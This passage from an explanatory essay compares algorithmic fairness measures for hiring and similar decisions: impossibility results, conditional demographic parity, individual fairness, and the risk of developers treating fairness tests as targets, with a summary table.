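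Their proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of unqualified people and $y$ the average score of qualified people, which must be the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b$$

For group A this is $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$, and for group B it is $0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions, including the useless one in which everyone's score is the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

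Demographic parity conflicts with these measures too. Calibrated scores must average 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so their averages can't be equal. For equalised odds, the selection rates are equal only if

$$0.5t + 0.5f = 0.3t + 0.7f$$

This simplifies to $t = f$, so the model would have to select unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates disappears for a perfect model, but even a perfect model can't satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ.

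In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) trace results like these back to debates over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that if the data for two groups differs at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate some other criterion. This remains true however many criteria are added to the list.

This is a good reason not to issue certificates of fairness. However, the theorem counts any difference between the groups in the average of some function of their features as a violation, and many such differences don't matter. Men and women may differ in average hair length, but that is no objection to a model that doesn't use hair length. Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria reduce the largest difference that could remain, so checking more criteria still has some value.

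An employer cannot infer from the impossibility results which measure to give up, because that depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Someone who goes to prison because of a false positive has a stronger complaint than a company that interviews an unsuitable applicant, so it seems reasonable to give more weight to false positive rates in sentencing and to true positive rates in hiring.

### Comparing people within strata

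When nobody knows which applicants are qualified, an auditor can compare applicants who are alike in some relevant way. Conditional demographic parity divides applicants into strata, such as by the department they applied to, and requires groups to have equal selection rates within each stratum. A related measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted applicants within each stratum. An auditor can then average the differences, weighting each stratum by its size.

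In the earlier example, a university's two departments each admit men and women at the same rate, but most women apply to the more competitive one. Overall, women make up 72 of the 120 applicants the university rejects (60%) and 28 of the 80 it accepts (35%), a disparity of 25 percentage points. Women make up 20% of both the rejected and the accepted applicants in the less competitive department, and 80% of both in the more competitive one, so the conditional disparity is zero.

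The Berkeley admissions figures have made this a standard argument for conditional measures. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts. The same can be true of counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision about an applicant would have had the same probability if the applicant's sex had been different. With a different sex, the applicant might also have chosen a different department. The paper proves that counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity in a simple model of the Berkeley case.

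The result of a conditional measure depends heavily on the choice of strata. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes the two extremes. With no strata, conditional demographic parity is ordinary demographic parity. If the strata separate people by every feature the model uses, the measure only requires the model to ignore the protected trait. If the strata are qualified and unqualified people, the measure is the same as equalised odds.

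Comparing people within strata assumes that the feature defining the strata is a legitimate reason for treating people differently, which the employer in a disparate impact case has to prove. In *Griggs*, the workers were challenging Duke Power's requirement of a high-school diploma. An auditor who divided them into those with and without a diploma would have found no disparity from the requirement in either group, because it treated everyone within each group alike.

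*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* proposes a test for insurers, under which a permitted feature must reflect real differences in risk consistently across groups and must not act as a proxy for the protected trait. Many features partly reflect risk and partly act as a proxy. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) warns that mathematics can't justify the choice of permitted features, which may themselves carry historical unfairness, so the justification has to come from law or knowledge of the field. Even a university department is debatable as a permitted feature, because applicants choose where to apply but the university decides how many places each department has.

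*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes conditional demographic disparity as a starting point for cases under European Union law, where judges decide whom to compare and how large a difference must be to count. For example, the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that required workers to have been employed for two years before claiming unfair dismissal. Among men, 77.4% could meet the requirement, compared with 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89. The Court considered the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. It said the best approach was to compare the shares of men and women who could and could not meet the rule, but it hasn't always done this. In a case about promotions in Bavaria's civil service, it looked only at part-time staff, 87% of whom were women.

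Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested the measure on three standard data sets, covering defendants, incomes and law students, and found that a method for reducing bias during training performed differently on each. They conclude that whether a system is lawful depends on the case and on the justification for the disparity. European law, like Title VII, allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if the rule is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges can use the measure to see how much of a gap remains after accounting for a proposed explanation, but they still have to decide whether to accept the explanation.

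Dividing applicants into strata also makes each sample smaller. An employer with 40 applicants from one group is unlikely to measure a disparity reliably after dividing them by education, experience and job.

### Choosing the wrong members of a group

If 30 members of group B are qualified and 70 are not, an employer that selects 40 of them has a ratio of 0.8 whether those 40 include all the qualified people or none. An employer can pass over qualified people without intending to. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into finance. A company that looks for finance graduates could recruit the same share of both groups but miss the strongest members of the minority.

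An employer could also deliberately choose unqualified members of a group and later cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that group again. Dwork and colleagues report a milder version, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates and the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

Their answer is individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It requires a distance $d(x, x')$ between every two people, which is near 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision and near 1 if they are very different. The model gives each person a probability of selection, and for every pair,

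$$\left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid x')\right| \le d(x, x')$$

If two applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances can differ by at most two percentage points. A fixed cut-off would usually break this rule, because applicants just either side of it have chances of 100% and 0%. The developer looks for the most useful model that satisfies the rule for every pair of applicants, which standard software can do efficiently.

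Suppose the distance is 0 between two qualified people or two unqualified people, and 1 between a qualified person and an unqualified one. An employer that selects the qualified members of A must then also select the qualified members of B, so it can't fill B's places with unqualified people. The selection rates can still differ. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible difference equals the smallest average distance people in one group would have to move to make the two groups alike. In this example, a fifth of group B would have to move from unqualified to qualified, a distance of 1 each, so the rates can differ by up to 20 percentage points, as they do under the perfect model.

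Dwork and colleagues call finding the distance one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Publishing it would make the disagreement public but wouldn't resolve it. In the delivery company's second model, an applicant with five years of unbroken work succeeds and one with a gap does not. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the two are similar, and the company and the rejected applicant disagree about that.

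Dwork and colleagues still see a use for demographic parity, and describe how to combine it with individual fairness as a form of affirmative action, for example where unequal schooling has kept people from developing their abilities. Requiring both in full can make the decisions useless. In the example with groups A and B, everyone would need the same chance of selection, whether or not they were qualified. Dwork and colleagues therefore keep the requirement of similar treatment within each group but relax it between groups. The strongest members of one group then count as similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their records differ. Feldman and colleagues repair data in a similar way, by matching people's ranks, and both methods would raise the same legal difficulty for employers in the United States.

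### A target for developers or a check afterwards

Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates is useful in a lawsuit, but they are more worried about developers who build models to pass the comparison. They criticize statistical significance tests as well as the four-fifths rule, because both use only selection rates.

Even in a lawsuit, these tests flag some practices that deserve little attention and pass others that deserve more. Raghavan and Kim object, as the First Circuit did in *Jones*, that the four-fifths rule can flag a small gap in selection rates at a highly selective employer but miss a much larger gap at a less selective one. Even a useless model that selects people at random will generally pass any test of this kind.

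Using these fairness tests as targets creates further problems. In traditional test design, a psychologist looks at the disparity alongside other evidence and decides whether to change the selection test. When software searches automatically for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8, it replaces that judgment. The developer may also want the model not to rely heavily on where people went to school, for example, but the software won't apply that constraint unless somebody specifies it. A developer who only needs to pass the fairness test has little reason to find out why the selection rates differed. Raghavan and Kim report that vendors often remove inputs that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat this until it passes.

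The result also depends on the test data, which the developer usually chooses. The model that selects 24 of B's 30 qualified people and 6 of the 70 unqualified ones has a ratio of 0.6. If the developer adds 25 qualified members of B to the test data and the model selects 20 of them, B's selection rate rises to 50 out of 125, or 40%. The ratio rises to 0.8, although the model and its effect on real applicants haven't changed.

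An honest developer can also get a misleading result. A model that selects two groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Some tools don't have a clear set of applicants. If a recruiter asks a platform for the ten best candidates, the developer has to decide whether to compare those ten with everyone on the platform, with people in the same industry or only with people who have suitable qualifications.

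Raghavan and Kim still see a role for selection rates. Courts can calculate them without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, and a large gap gives the employer a reason to explain itself. The prospect of that scrutiny also encourages companies to look for less discriminatory models. But they also want developers to report, before releasing a model, its accuracy overall and for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing in every group. Reporting accuracy would reveal the problem with the random model, which passes a comparison of selection rates.

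They don't think that passing such an audit should protect a company from later claims. Testing both before and after release partly makes up for the information missing at each stage. Before release, a developer has labelled data but has to guess who will apply, while an auditor working after release has data on the real applicants but doesn't know how the rejected ones would have done.

A target and a later check are hard to keep separate, because a developer who knows about the check will aim to pass it. Other measures can also become targets. In the police example, a developer could equalise error rates by making more mistakes. This is a reason to ask companies to report several measures that are hard to manipulate together, rather than replace the four-fifths rule with a threshold for another measure.

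| Measure | Data needed | What a failure means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | Decisions and group membership | The employer selects one group much less often | A perfect model can fail and a random one can pass |
| Equal opportunity | Also who is qualified, including among those rejected | The model overlooks more of one group's qualified people | Biased labels distort it, and it ignores false positives |
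| Equalised odds | The same as for equal opportunity | The model makes one kind of mistake more often in one group | A developer can satisfy it by making more mistakes |
| Predictive parity | Decisions, group membership and the outcomes of people selected | People selected from one group succeed less often | It ignores qualified people whom the employer rejects |
| Calibration within groups | Scores, group membership and outcomes at every score | The same score means different things in different groups | Scores can satisfy it while revealing very little |
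| Conditional demographic disparity | Decisions, group membership and the feature that defines the strata | A gap remains between people who are alike in that feature | The choice of strata can hide the problem |
| Individual fairness | An agreed distance between every two people | Similar people have very different chances | People disagree about who is similar |

An employer that has already used a model can calculate the disparate impact ratio and, after a year or two, the precision. To estimate the true positive rate, it would also need to learn how some of the rejected applicants would have done. It could find out by hiring a small random sample of them, but few employers are likely to do this.
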